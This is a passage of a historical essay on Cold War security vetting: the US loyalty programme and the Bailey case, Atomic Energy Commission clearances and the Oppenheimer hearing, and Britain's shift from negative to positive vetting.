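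Supporters also had to show that wrongly dismissing someone did less harm than keeping a disloyal employee. The majority in *Bailey* held that nobody had a right to a government job, so the President could refuse to accept even a small risk. But Edgerton pointed out that the public hardly distinguished disloyalty from treason, and that a person dismissed for disloyalty could not get normal work anywhere. He thought the government suffered too, because independent-minded people would not want to work for it.

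Finally, testing everyone had to be affordable. A routine check that found nothing cost the Commission about $5, while a full field investigation cost about $230. The cheap checks were not thorough. The Commission searched its own records on two samples totalling 20,000 existing employees and found 40 cases that warranted an FBI loyalty investigation. It estimated that it would find about 3,500 more by searching the same way among the remaining 1.77 million. Yet the Defense and Commerce Departments lacked the resources to fully investigate everyone in sensitive jobs.

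By the end of 1953 the Commission had completed almost 160,000 checks for non-sensitive jobs under Eisenhower's order. Even at $5 each, they cost as much as nearly 3,500 full investigations. The money came from different budgets, but if the purpose was to protect secrets, the government as a whole was spending it on the wrong people. The argument for testing holds for people in sensitive jobs but not for everyone else.

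### The dismissal of Dorothy Bailey

Dorothy Bailey trained staff at the US Employment Service. She was 39 and earned $8,000 a year, according to TIME. She had joined the government in 1939, lost her job in a staff cut in 1947 and returned the next year on condition that she pass a loyalty investigation.

In July 1948 a regional loyalty board wrote to her that it had information that she was or had been a communist and had belonged to two organisations on the Attorney General's list. She admitted briefly belonging to one, the American League for Peace and Democracy, and denied the rest under oath. She said that as a student in 1932 she had attended one communist meeting, for a seminar on party platforms.

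Her pastor and three officials from her agency spoke for her at the hearing, and nobody testified against her. One board member asked whether she had written to the Red Cross about its practice of separating blood by the donor's race, and what she thought of the practice. The board found reasonable grounds to believe her disloyal. She appealed with affidavits from about 70 people, but the Loyalty Review Board upheld the decision in February 1949.

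The case against her came from unsworn statements to the FBI. One informant had inferred that she was a communist from the people she knew. Her union had factional quarrels, so she asked whether the informants had been active in it. The Review Board's chairman replied that he had not "the slightest knowledge as to who they were". He knew only that the FBI considered them reliable. On this account, the board had little basis for judging the informants itself, although Truman's order required investigators to provide that basis.

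In March 1950 the appeals court upheld Bailey's dismissal by two votes to one, though it struck down a three-year ban on federal employment as an unlawful punishment. The majority held, without deciding whether she was disloyal, that the President should not have to choose between keeping someone he reasonably suspected and revealing his informants. Edgerton dissented, arguing that the government could use anonymous tips to look for evidence but had to clear the employee if it found none. His argument was stronger, at least for a job like Bailey's, because keeping her in a post with no access to secrets risked very little even if the informants were right.

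The Supreme Court split evenly in 1951, which left the decision against Bailey in place. Clark, who as Attorney General had urged Truman to adopt the programme, was by then a justice and took no part. In 1957 the Court overturned John Service's dismissal, partly because the State Department had broken its own hearing rules. Handler argues that the programme, though intended as a purge, ended up giving later federal employees stronger legal protection, including enforceable rights to a fair procedure and a lawyer.

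### How many people lost their jobs

The reference works give about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations between 1947 and 1956. Kutler uses these figures, and the Truman Library quotes them from a book that calls the dismissal figure an estimate and says that more than five million people were screened. Official counts from the time are lower and cover shorter periods. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reports an early count from Clark, and *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951), from the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reports one that the Loyalty Review Board gave in April 1951. Lay's papers contain the Commission's final loyalty totals and its first figures for Eisenhower's programme.

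| Source | Programme and period | Dismissed | Resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Loyalty, early count | 59 recommended for dismissal | 883 |
| Press | Loyalty, 1947 to April 1951 | 308 | about 3,100 |
| Lay | Loyalty, 1947–53 | 560, including refused applicants | 6,828, including withdrawn applications |
| Lay | Security, 28 May to 31 December 1953 | 1,086 | 1,400 |
| Kutler | Both, 1947–56 | about 2,700 | about 12,000 |

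In Clark's early count, the FBI's name check had cleared 2,110,521 employees, and 6,344 had needed further investigation. By the end of the loyalty programme, boards had received reports on 26,236 people. Of these, 18,279 had been cleared or were still awaiting a decision, and the Army handled 569 under separate laws.

The counts differ mainly because they cover different programmes. The 560 people in the loyalty total had lost or been refused jobs on loyalty grounds. The security total also included people with criminal convictions, drinkers and others whose loyalty nobody had questioned. The Commission later counted 8,008 "security risks" who had left, 5,912 of them for reasons unrelated to loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*. Adding the loyalty programme's dismissals and resignations to the 8,008 gives about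 15,400, close to the 14,700 in the reference works. The familiar figures therefore probably combine the two programmes, and should not be read as a count of people removed for disloyalty.

Resignations are harder to interpret. Some people certainly left to avoid a hearing. At the State Department, 51 left before the board decided their cases, and the board had already voted to bring charges against at least 20 of them. But the 1,400 resignations under Eisenhower's order included those of anyone with unfavourable information in their file, whether or not they knew about it. About 171,700 federal employees resigned for all reasons between June and December 1953, so some of the 1,400 would have left anyway.

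The security figures were also unreliable. Many military installations had not reported, and the Commission told agencies to count some ordinary dismissals as security cases. The Air Force's chief security officer told reporters he would bet that as many as 95 per cent of its cases were really about unsuitability. The State Department reported 590 security cases, 11 of them subversive, but the Commission reported 117 for the department, 43 of them subversive. Rackow's total of 2,727 departures for 1953 is too high because it adds overlapping categories. The Commission counted 2,486 people.

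The White House announced 1,456 departures of federal employees in October 1953 and more than 2,200 in January 1954, and leading Republicans spoke as if these were all subversives. Only 429 of the 2,486 people who had left by the end of 1953 had information about subversive activities or associations in their files, and such information did not prove that they were disloyal. Senator Joseph McCarthy named 61 State Department employees as communists or loyal to the party. According to Snow, the loyalty and security process found only four of them unfit for employment, two of those on security grounds.

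There is little sign that the boards caught spies. The loyalty programme failed to detect Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee who passed documents to a Soviet agent. Kutler writes that the Commission admitted in 1954 that it had uncovered no communist or fellow traveller. In Rackow's more cautious account of that year's hearings, the Commission's chairman, Philip Young, told senators that he did not know whether any of the 429 were communists.

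## Clearance tied to access: the Atomic Energy Commission's system

The Atomic Energy Commission investigated people because they were going to see secrets, whereas the loyalty programme covered everyone on the federal payroll. In principle, the Commission did not need to investigate a person who would never see those secrets, whatever their politics.

The rule came from section 10 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act, which required every atomic contractor to agree in writing that nobody would see Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated them and reported to the Commission on their "character, associations, and loyalty". The Commission then had to determine that giving the person access "will not endanger the common defense or security". Hewlett and Duncan (1972) write in *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, that the Commission had trouble convincing J. Edgar Hoover that the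 FBI's job was to collect the evidence and the Commission's was to judge it. The Commission would not even give his agents free access to its sites and files.

The Act did not always tie clearance to access. It also required an FBI investigation of everyone the Commission employed, including people who would see no Restricted Data. This mattered less because companies and universities ran the plants and laboratories under contract. For contractors' workers who needed no Restricted Data, the Commission asked only for a local check, and only at certain sites.

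### How a Q clearance worked

The Commission called its permission to see Restricted Data a *Q clearance*. An applicant filled in a security questionnaire and gave fingerprints. The FBI checked the prints and its files, interviewed people who knew the applicant, and sent its findings to the Commission, whose security staff evaluated them.

Most cases were routine. Sometimes the FBI found habits that had no bearing on security but suggested the person would be a poor employee, and the Commission then invited the contractor to read the information and decide whether to hire the person. If there was doubt about security, the staff held the case for the director of security, who could pass it up to the general manager and the five commissioners.

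At first, the staff had no published standard for these decisions. The Commission issued one in January 1949 and revised it in November 1950. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1951) reprints the revised criteria, which sorted damaging information into two categories. The first created a presumption of risk and included espionage, membership of an organisation on the Attorney General's list, lying on the questionnaire, and untreated alcoholism. The second, in which officials had to weigh how serious the matter was, covered sympathy with communism, close friendships with communists, carelessness with secrets, dishonesty and homosexuality. Many of the criteria also applied to the applicant's spouse.

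Much of this evidence was the same as in a loyalty case. The Commission sought it on fewer people, but a radical past counted against a physicist at Los Alamos much as it did against a clerk in Washington. The main difference was how officials were supposed to use it. The criteria called for an "over-all, common-sense judgment" that took account of the job and weighed the risk against the loss of the person's services. A loyalty board had no reason to consider how much the government needed an employee, because that had no bearing on whether the employee was loyal.

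An applicant whose eligibility was in doubt received a letter setting out the damaging information in as much detail as security allowed, and had ten days to answer. The local manager then appointed a board of three people with Q clearances, including, if possible, one who knew the applicant's field. The applicant could bring a lawyer and witnesses and could challenge a board member for bias. But the board could accept hearsay, the applicant could not see the FBI's reports, and informants did not have to appear.

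The board had to recommend refusal unless it found that clearance would not endanger security. This put the burden on the applicant and was at least as strict as the "reasonable doubt" standard that Truman adopted for loyalty cases in 1951. The board's recommendation went to the local manager, who had to find out how a refusal would affect the atomic programme but could not tell the applicant the answer. If the manager opposed clearance, the applicant could appeal to a review board in Washington. The general manager made the final decision.

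### Numbers, delays and cost

Between January 1947 and the end of 1950, the FBI investigated about 200,000 people for the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission looked further into about 2,300 cases, just over 1 per cent, before deciding. It cleared about 700 of these people. The other 1,600 either left before a decision or failed to get a clearance. The Commission did not count these two groups separately, so 1,600 is an upper limit on refusals. Some of those who left may have had reasons unrelated to clearance.

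The system was slow at first. In November 1947 Admiral John Gingrich, the director of security, had more than 6,000 requests waiting at the FBI and almost 7,000 finished investigations waiting for his own staff. The Commission was therefore holding up clearances at least as much as the FBI was. Two lawyers who advised the Commission that summer, Archibald Alexander and Robert Finley, had expected 74,000 clearances in 1947. At that pace the two backlogs together were about two months' work, which is consistent with the wait of about 60 days recorded for one weapons test.

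To shorten the queue, Gingrich let field offices approve clear-cut cases from April 1948. The Commission also let people start work before the FBI had finished investigating them. By June 1948 Gingrich had personally signed more than 1,500 emergency clearances, and in July local managers gained the power to issue them to essential staff if preliminary checks found nothing damaging. Hewlett and Duncan report that this worried Gingrich. His concern was justified, because Fuchs had passed similar checks in Britain. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican critic of the Commission, later cited the number of emergency clearances as evidence of mismanagement, but most members of the joint congressional committee on atomic energy found no reason to condemn its security procedures.

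Money was a smaller problem than time. If each investigation cost about $230, as the Civil Service Commission's full field investigations did, 200,000 of them would have cost about $46 million over four years. In January 1951 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission $1.065 billion in a single supplementary appropriation.

### Re-examining the wartime staff

During the war, the government set no uniform standard for clearances, and commanders such as Groves used their own judgement. The Commission could not stop the atomic programme while the FBI investigated everyone in it, so people from the wartime project kept their access in the meantime, as Fuchs did in 1947.

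Re-examining these people produced some of the Commission's hardest cases. Boards of officials settled most of them, but the most difficult went to the commissioners. David Lilienthal, the first chairman, dreaded having "to play God" on one-sided evidence from FBI detectives. He thought refusing a physicist a clearance was like giving him a police record without a trial. One case at Brookhaven, a laboratory on Long Island, involved a four-month suspension while the Commission decided.

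Alexander and Finley read the files of 67 people with damaging information against them and concluded that the Commission had done "substantial justice". They still wanted written standards and a way to appeal, but warned that hearings might expose the FBI's informants. In April 1948 the Commission gave the wartime staff a right to a hearing, and job applicants outside the programme got the same right in September 1950.

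There was good reason to treat the wartime staff more carefully, because some had skills that were hard to replace and all of them already knew secrets. A physicist who lost his clearance would still know how a bomb worked, so withdrawing it protected only what he had not yet learned.

The 200,000 investigations covered all the staff inherited from the Army as well as new recruits. At most 1,600 people from the two groups combined left or failed to get clearances, so the re-examination did not become a purge.

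### Students who did no secret work

The Commission also paid for fellowships in the physical and biomedical sciences. The National Research Council, a scientific body outside the Commission, chose the fellows. They did no secret research and saw no Restricted Data, so if clearance depended on access, they needed no investigation.

In June 1948 the Commission learned that one fellowship applicant had belonged to the Communist Party. Lilienthal and three other commissioners agreed to award the fellowship anyway. The fifth, Lewis Strauss, had missed the meeting and disagreed when he read the minutes. He argued that the programme trained people the Commission might later want to hire, and that a fellow it could not clear took a place from someone who could be cleared. The Commission's lawyers found that the law did not require a security check.

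Strauss's argument depended on the programme being a way to recruit staff for secret work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and now chaired the Commission's General Advisory Committee of scientists, denied this in *A Letter to Senator McMahon* (1949). He cited an estimate that even in the most relevant fields no more than 15 per cent of scientists would work on atomic energy programmes. The country needed the discoveries of the rest too, and he pointed out that a French communist, Frédéric Joliot, had helped to discover the artificial radioactive materials that the main peaceful use of atomic energy then depended on. He also doubted that investigating a student would predict much, since a blameless record at twenty did not guarantee loyalty at thirty.

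The dispute became public in May 1949 over Hans Freistadt, a physics student at the University of North Carolina and avowed communist who held a $1,600 fellowship. A congressman asked Lilienthal whether he would keep a communist in school at the government's expense. "I would," he replied, according to TIME. *Molehill to Mountain*, an article on the affair, recounts that Freistadt lost his fellowship. The university removed him from his part-time teaching job on 24 May, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Firing Fought in New York UNC*.

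Senator Joseph O'Mahoney then proposed an amendment to the Commission's funding bill. It would have let the Attorney General bar any fellow, after an FBI report on their "character, associations, and loyalty", if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the person disloyal. The Federation of American Scientists called this the most important immediate issue before it. The amendment took the FBI investigation from the Atomic Energy Act and the disloyalty standard from Truman's order, and would have applied both to students with no access to anything secret.

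Scientists disagreed about how much loyalty checking to accept. The heads of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council accepted a sworn statement from each fellow that he was not a communist. Five leading members of the American Institute of Physics also called the statement reasonable, but opposed FBI investigations. In the issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that carried Oppenheimer's letter, Leo Szilard replied that if the government could reasonably demand a statement, it could reasonably check whether the statement was true, and would next want to check fellows of the planned National Science Foundation. The Federation of American Scientists reported an amendment to the foundation's bill that bore out his prediction. It would have required the FBI to certify the loyalty of the foundation's employees and fellows.

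The Federation's leaders instead proposed that, if O'Mahoney's amendment passed, the Commission should offer fellowships only to people who needed classified information. This would have kept investigation tied to access, but it would have ended the Commission's support for students in open science. Congress did demand FBI investigations of all the fellows. A Commission official later called the loss of the programme a severe blow and blamed it on the difficulty of certifying applicants' loyalty.

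Congress was entitled to decide whose education it would pay for, but that decision was about public money rather than protecting secrets. It was also a poor way to save money, since investigating seven fellows at $230 each would have cost as much as Freistadt's fellowship.

### The Oppenheimer case

Political pressure could also affect clearances for secret work. In December 1948 Lilienthal's Commission cleared Frank Graham, the president of the University of North Carolina, against the advice of Gingrich and its own review board. Graham had joined several organisations that critics called communist-influenced. Senator Eugene Millikin told Lilienthal that he did not doubt Graham's integrity, but that refusing a loyal man was wiser than undermining public confidence.

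Oppenheimer had urged the opposite approach, telling his advisory committee in June 1948 that officials should have enough courage to take a reasonable risk in favour of an individual. His own clearance was an example of such a risk. He had associated with communists in the 1930s, and his wife and brother had belonged to the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance in 1943 despite this record because he considered Oppenheimer essential. In 1947 the commissioners, including Strauss, reviewed his FBI file and let him keep his access.

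By 1953 Oppenheimer had powerful opponents. In October 1949 his committee had advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Strauss, who had pressed Truman to build it, was now chairman of the Commission. In November 1953 William Borden, formerly the chief aide of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets, and in December the Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him a letter of charges.

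Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends, relatives and donations before and during the war. The most damaging was about Haakon Chevalier, a friend who told him in early 1943 of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but waited months before telling Army security officers. He then gave them a false account and at first would not name Chevalier. Nichols also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman had ordered work on it, and had discouraged other scientists from joining.

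A three-member board heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The transcript runs to 993 pages (Linder, 2020, *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*). All three members found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but they voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan, the majority, thought he had shown a serious disregard for the security system, was open to influence and had not been candid with them. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. They applied the "clearly consistent" standard of Eisenhower's 1953 order, and wrote that they might have decided differently if the rules had allowed more practical judgement.

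Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented. He pointed out that the Commission had known nearly all of this when it kept Oppenheimer on in 1947, and thought it unfair to condemn him for the same facts seven years later.

On 29 June the commissioners voted four to one to uphold the refusal of Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority opinion, in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, rested on his character and associations, not on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. The majority held that a person with his access had to meet "exemplary standards of reliability, self-discipline, and trustworthiness", and that he had repeatedly shown "a willful disregard" of security obligations. It gave particular weight to his admission under oath that he had lied to the security officers in 1943, and to the fact that he was still seeing Chevalier in 1953.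 Thomas Murray voted with the majority but went further and called Oppenheimer disloyal.

Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, dissented. He thought the decision should depend on whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, deliberately or by accident. Years of surveillance had produced no evidence that he ever had. Smyth saw the bad conduct as a handful of incidents in a long career, and thought that losing Oppenheimer's advice would itself weaken the country.

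The board's findings did not contradict each other, because a loyal person can be a security risk. Lying to a security officer about an approach on behalf of a foreign power is also serious, and in 1943 it would have justified removing most people. But by 1954 the government had eleven more years of evidence about how Oppenheimer handled secrets, and that record was a better guide to what he would do next than the old lie. Smyth's reading kept clearance tied to access, while the majority treated clearance partly as a reward for good conduct.

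The Commission could have protected its secrets without holding the hearing. Oppenheimer was by then only a consultant, and his contract was due to expire the day after the vote. The physicist Isidor Rabi told the board that if the Commission did not want Oppenheimer's advice, it could stop consulting him. The need-to-know rule would have kept new secrets from him without a judgement on his character.

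In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's records and responsibilities, vacated the 1954 Oppenheimer decision. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) cites a "flawed process" that broke the Commission's own regulations, and evidence of bias and unfairness that emerged later. The 1950 rules had told board members to avoid "the attitude of a prosecutor" and to treat a hearing as an inquiry. In 1954 the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, cross-examined Oppenheimer like a hostile witness, using secret documents that the defence had not seen. The FBI had also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss.

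Granholm's order concluded that the Commission's leaders had reviewed Oppenheimer's case less out of concern for Restricted Data than to discredit him in the debate over nuclear weapons. It did not decide whether he should have had a clearance.

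## Negative and positive vetting in Britain

Britain began the post-war years with a much lighter system than the American one. Under *negative vetting*, MI5 checked a person's name against its existing records, and if it found nothing, nobody inquired further. The person usually did not know about the check. In the early 1950s, Britain introduced *positive vetting*, in which investigators looked into a person's life, views and character whether or not any record existed.

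Suppose a physicist applies for a secret post. She has never joined a political party, but she is deep in debt and lives with a brother who is a communist. A negative check would probably clear her, because MI5 has no file under her name. By the early 1960s officials also searched criminal records, but that search would find nothing either, because debt is not a crime. Positive vetting combined record checks with a questionnaire, referees and interviews, according to Lomas in *Security, scandal and the Security Commission Report, 1981*. The physicist would have to describe her family and career and say whether she had ever belonged to a communist or fascist organisation. Her referees might well mention her debt or her brother, and officials would then have to decide whether either made her a security risk.

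### The purge procedure of 1948

On 15 March 1948 Attlee told the House of Commons that no known communist would be allowed to do work "vital to the security of the State". The rule covered party members and anyone associated with the party closely enough to raise "legitimate doubts" about their reliability, and it also applied to active fascists (Hansard, 1948). The government would try to move these people to non-secret work, and Attlee expected dismissals mainly among specialists whose skills the civil service could not use elsewhere.

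Britain's policy was narrower than Truman's loyalty test of the year before, because a communist could keep a job that involved no secrets. Ministers determined how much narrower by deciding which work was vital. By June the air minister had ruled that every job in the Air Ministry's headquarters was vital. Attlee denied that this extended the policy, according to Hansard for 21 June 1948.

Attlee explained the procedure in a debate reported in Hansard for 25 March 1948. The department would tell the employee what it had against them, in as much detail as it could without revealing its sources, and consider their reply. If the minister thought there was a case, he would send the evidence to three advisers outside the department. The employee could appear before them and bring other people to speak for them. The minister then made the decision and could reject the advice. Attlee did not want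 ministers to disclose whether they had rejected it.

Attlee said the advisers would be retired civil servants. *Britain's Cold War Security Purge* (Hennessy and Brownfeld, 1982) reports that one of the places went to a former leader of the post office workers' union, because the Trades Union Congress had complained that unions had no representatives at the hearings. The government sent suspected staff on leave while it negotiated the procedure with the civil service unions (Hansard, 6 May 1948). Dismissal meant losing a civil service pension, and Attlee answered "No, Sir" when asked to guarantee the income of people who could not find comparable work (Hansard, 24 March 1948).

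Some MPs thought he had changed his mind about civil liberties. In 1937, while in opposition, he had attacked the government for dismissing five dockyard workers on security grounds without a hearing, and had called necessity the defence of "every tyrant and dictator". Harold Davies, a Labour MP, now read those words back to him. The new procedure addressed part of the 1937 complaint because it disclosed the charges to the accused, which the dockyard workers had never known.

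Nigel Birch, a Conservative, raised a more practical problem. He recalled a photograph of Attlee giving what looked like the communist salute, and asked what a security officer would make of a similar picture of a junior civil servant. Attlee replied that everyone on the Republican side in Spain had used that salute, Catholics included, and that this showed why people with enough knowledge had to assess the evidence. Attlee was right about the salute, but a junior official could not be sure that the assessor would know that.

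Lomas (2025) argues in *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present* that an unofficial purge had been going on long before Attlee announced the official one. According to Gonzales's (2026) review of the book, published under the same title, Lomas sees the announcement as a public acknowledgement of secret screening that had continued since the war.

Employees of private firms with secret government contracts had no right to go before the three advisers. Officials considered a similar panel in 1949 but feared that it would spread knowledge of secrets and of MI5's methods. The government instead used its rights under the contracts to make firms take people off secret work. A firm with no other work for such a person would probably dismiss them. Holmes found that officials regarded this as a matter between employer and employee. In a later case, however, described in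 Hansard's *Dismissal of Mr Lang*, Lord Chorley complained that the Minister of Supply had compelled Imperial Chemical Industries to dismiss its assistant solicitor on security grounds. In 1956 the government agreed to extend some form of appeal to contractors' staff.

### From party membership to spying

Attlee argued that Communist Party membership could involve loyalty to another power, and that some members, though not necessarily all, would act on it. Because the government had no way of telling which, he concluded that the only prudent course was to keep them all away from secrets.

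Officials had already made this argument in a paper for the Committee of Subversive Activities, a Cabinet committee of ministers and civil servants. They wrote that nobody could separate "the sheep from the goats". They also cited the Canadian inquiry into Gouzenko's documents, which had found communists who agreed to spy although they clearly knew it was a crime. Holmes dates the paper to May 1949, but Hennessy and Brownfeld date the committee's first paper to 29 May 1947. The earlier date must be right, because the committee discussed the paper in June 1947.

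The argument requires only that a communist with access to secrets be more likely than a non-communist colleague to agree to pass them on. The Canadian evidence supported this, although it could not show how many communists would have refused. The rule also did fairly little harm to anyone for whom the civil service could find an equally good job elsewhere.

The officials recognised that the main weakness of a ban on Communist Party members was that it would miss the people who mattered most, because Soviet intelligence would tell its spies not to join. The committee agreed that an outright ban on communists in government was unrealistic. It preferred to move them discreetly to less sensitive work, in case the party claimed victimisation.

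Their objection applies to spies whom Soviet intelligence already controlled, but it is weaker for people who joined the Communist Party first and became spies later. A rule like this could reduce the number of such potential recruits. MI5 had noticed Nunn May at a party meeting years before he spied, so the rule might have kept him off the atomic project. It would not have excluded Fuchs, who had avoided open politics.

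### A secret scheme for a few hundred posts

Negative vetting took few resources, but by 1950 departments were asking for more of it than MI5 could provide. The service ministries wanted checks on some 33,000 headquarters staff and had another 360,000 people at their outstations. MI5 could check at most 2,500 people a week, so the outstations alone would have taken at least 144 weeks.

Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, put the problem to the Committee of Subversive Activities on 5 April 1950. Members suggested leaving out typists, messengers and others who saw secrets only occasionally, and concentrating on scientists and senior officials. The police could make a more "positive" inquiry into this smaller group by discreetly questioning their family and friends. The committee set up the Committee of Positive Vetting to work out the details. The Treasury supervised it, and its members came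 from MI5 and the main departments that handled secrets.

The new committee reported in October and proposed positive vetting for anyone whose post gave them knowledge of "the whole of a vital secret process", or of the whole of an important section of one. The same test applied to secret equipment, policies and strategic plans, if disclosure would be of crucial value to an enemy. Holmes calculates that this excluded more than 90 per cent of the atomic workforce. He also thinks it would have covered both Fuchs and Nunn May. Fuchs would certainly have qualified, but Nunn May, who knew mainly about reactors, would have qualified only under the wording about an important section.

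Limiting positive vetting to people with access to the most sensitive secrets was a sensible use of investigators' time, because those people could do the most damage. The policy depended on the need-to-know rule, because if a laboratory had let its junior staff see everything, they would all have needed positive vetting.

Accounts differ on how many posts were on the first list. The Committee of Subversive Activities had guessed 200. In October 1950, after consulting departments, the Committee of Positive Vetting counted between 700 and 720, and it expected MPs to accept a scheme that covered fewer than 1,000 people. Lomas gives a figure of around 1,000 for the start of vetting in 1951, which is probably a rounded limit that officials used when they described the scheme.

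Ministers approved the proposals in November 1950. At this stage the people under investigation were not supposed to know, and the committee wanted the whole policy to remain a "jealously guarded secret". Secrecy was another reason to keep the numbers low, since a large programme would have needed less experienced police officers, who might give it away. Even a small programme would have been hard to hide for long, because any friend the police questioned could mention it.

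The committee had looked at the American system, with its long questionnaire and open police inquiries, and called it "repugnant to British thinking". It also learned that Canadian field investigators rarely found anything that was not already in written records. It still recommended field inquiries, presumably because catching one spy like Fuchs would have justified many fruitless interviews.

### From secret inquiries to an announced procedure

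The secret version did not last long. In July 1951, at a conference with the United States and Canada on atomic security, the British delegation proposed that nobody should see classified atomic information without passing an "open enquiry" into their loyalty, character and background. This went against the British plan because the government would have to announce the policy and defend it in Parliament, where Labour had a majority of only six, and would have to investigate people whose information was not vital to national security.

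The Committee of Positive Vetting considered limiting open inquiries to atomic work, which the public already regarded as unusually secret. But it concluded that no thinking person would believe atomic secrets mattered more than secrets about guided missiles or biological warfare. It therefore advised ministers to accept the whole proposal and face the political difficulties. On 17 August, the Committee of Subversive Activities agreed.

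Labour lost the general election that October, and Churchill's government made the announcement. The statement, now catalogued in an archive as the Ministry of Technology's *Press statement, released 8/1/52* (1952), described a procedure for checking staff on "exceptionally secret work", especially those with access to atomic information.

Openness was also fairer to candidates, though officials had seen it mainly as a political problem. A candidate who knew about the investigation could correct a mistake or explain an old friendship. Under the 1950 plan, somebody could have lost a promotion because of a neighbour's gossip without knowing that the police had made enquiries.

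### Why Britain adopted positive vetting

Kassimeris and Price attribute the reform to Fuchs, and the dates support them. The committee that designed positive vetting was formed five weeks after his trial, and his case had shown that a check of the files could miss a spy. But other things also influenced the design. The discussion in April 1950 was largely about MI5's workload, and Holmes points to the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950.

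According to Gonzales, Lomas sees the defection of Burgess and Maclean in May 1951 as the main reason Britain introduced positive vetting. The defection also exposed how little the Foreign Office knew about its staff. Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, described the two men's careers to the Commons in November 1955, in a speech printed in Hansard. Maclean had joined before the war through a competitive examination, with an excellent report from his college that did not mention his extreme left-wing views. After what looked like a nervous breakdown in Cairo, he had five months of medical treatment and then became head of the American Department. Burgess joined as a temporary press officer in 1944. He won a permanent post partly because nobody at the Foreign Office knew that his earlier war work had been unsatisfactory. The Foreign Office later reprimanded him severely for an indiscretion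 about intelligence matters and sent him to Washington on a trial basis.

Macmillan asked whether the House would have barred a man in the 1930s for having expressed communist sympathies as a student, and MPs called out "No". This was a reasonable defence of Maclean's appointment, but it did not explain why nobody had looked into his past afterwards. Lomas and Murphy, in *The Foreign Office ‘Thought Police’*, found that the Foreign Office's own security officers had struggled against colleagues who avoided even basic precautions. The defections forced the Foreign Office to reconsider.

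Lomas's explanation is hard to reconcile with the timing, because ministers had approved positive vetting six months before the two men fled. The scheme already covered character as well as loyalty. The defections can explain only what happened afterwards, and Holmes found that they mainly helped the government politically by making a stricter system easier to defend.

A third explanation is that Britain wanted to satisfy Washington. Kassimeris and Price, citing Hennessy and Brownfeld, say that Attlee's government needed to show the Americans it was serious about security after Fuchs. Hennessy and Brownfeld wrote before the main committee's files were opened. Holmes later used those files, which contain unusually direct evidence of this motive. In August 1951 the Committee of Positive Vetting wrote, "We want the Americans atomic secrets", and said that Washington would not cooperate unless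 Britain asked candidates directly about communist associations, and that even this might not be enough. Lord Portal warned that substantial changes to the proposals could have a "disastrous" effect on collaboration.

According to Gonzales, Lomas regards positive vetting as a distinctly British solution rather than a knee-jerk response to American pressure. This fits the 1950 scheme, whose designers deliberately avoided American methods, but not the version Britain announced in 1952, which used a questionnaire and open inquiries much like those the designers had found repugnant. Lomas himself partly attributes the increase from 1,000 posts to 11,000 to American calls for tighter atomic security.

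The Fuchs case therefore best explains why Britain designed positive vetting, and the hope of American cooperation why it became public and grew. Burgess and Maclean probably affected the timing and politics more than the decision itself. They influenced the next reforms, in 1956, more.

### Character defects and the 1956 advice

After the debate on Burgess and Maclean, the government asked a group of senior politicians from both main parties to review security in the public services. The group, the Conference of Privy Councillors, found nothing fundamentally wrong but recommended several changes. Anthony Eden, the prime minister, told MPs on 8 March 1956 that he accepted them all (Hansard). The government published only a summary of the group's report.

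The Conference advised the government to continue "tilting the balance" in borderline cases towards protecting the state and away from the rights of the individual. For example, an official living with a communist husband or wife might have to leave secret work for that reason alone. The word "continue" means that departments were already resolving doubts in the state's favour.

The Conference also warned about "character defects" much like those in Eisenhower's 1953 order, naming drunkenness, drug addiction, homosexuality and "loose living". Kenneth Younger, who opened the debate for Labour on 21 March 1956, pointed out that serious debt was just as dangerous (Hansard). He thought that if gay officials were a greater risk than others, it was probably because sex between men was still illegal. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967, but the Foreign Office, which had discriminated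 against gay men since 1951, kept its ban until 1991. Between 1979 and 1986 it withdrew the clearances of 35 officials, 11 of them for homosexuality. Its own reviews acknowledged that the ban increased the risk of blackmail.

Younger accepted that vetting had to favour the state to some extent. Vetting is meant to prevent an offence, so the evidence will usually be weaker than a criminal court would require, and nobody has a right to handle secret papers. He added that a transfer could ruin a career as effectively as a prison sentence. The policy's harm depended largely on what other work was available. An administrator could move to another ministry fairly easily, but a weapons physicist might have no other job to move to.

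This made the right of appeal more important, but the government widened the grounds for removal without strengthening the appeal much. In July 1956 Eden refused to reconsider whether suspects should receive the case against them in writing or be able to appeal to a High Court judge (Hansard, 26 July 1956). The advisers' new terms of reference covered party members, people who had recently sympathised with communism and people "susceptible to Communist pressure" (Hansard, 1957). Cases that rested only on character defects did not go to the advisers, so an official removed from secret work for drinking had less protection than one removed for belonging to the Communist Party.

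### How positive vetting spread

Younger had also warned against vetting too many people, because investigators with more cases could give less time and skill to each. The number of posts that required positive vetting nevertheless reached 27,000 by 1961 and about 68,000 by 1980. Outsiders learned little about how vetting worked. When an MP asked the government to publish its procedures in 1983, the minister referred her to four official reports, the earliest from 1962 (Hansard, 1983).

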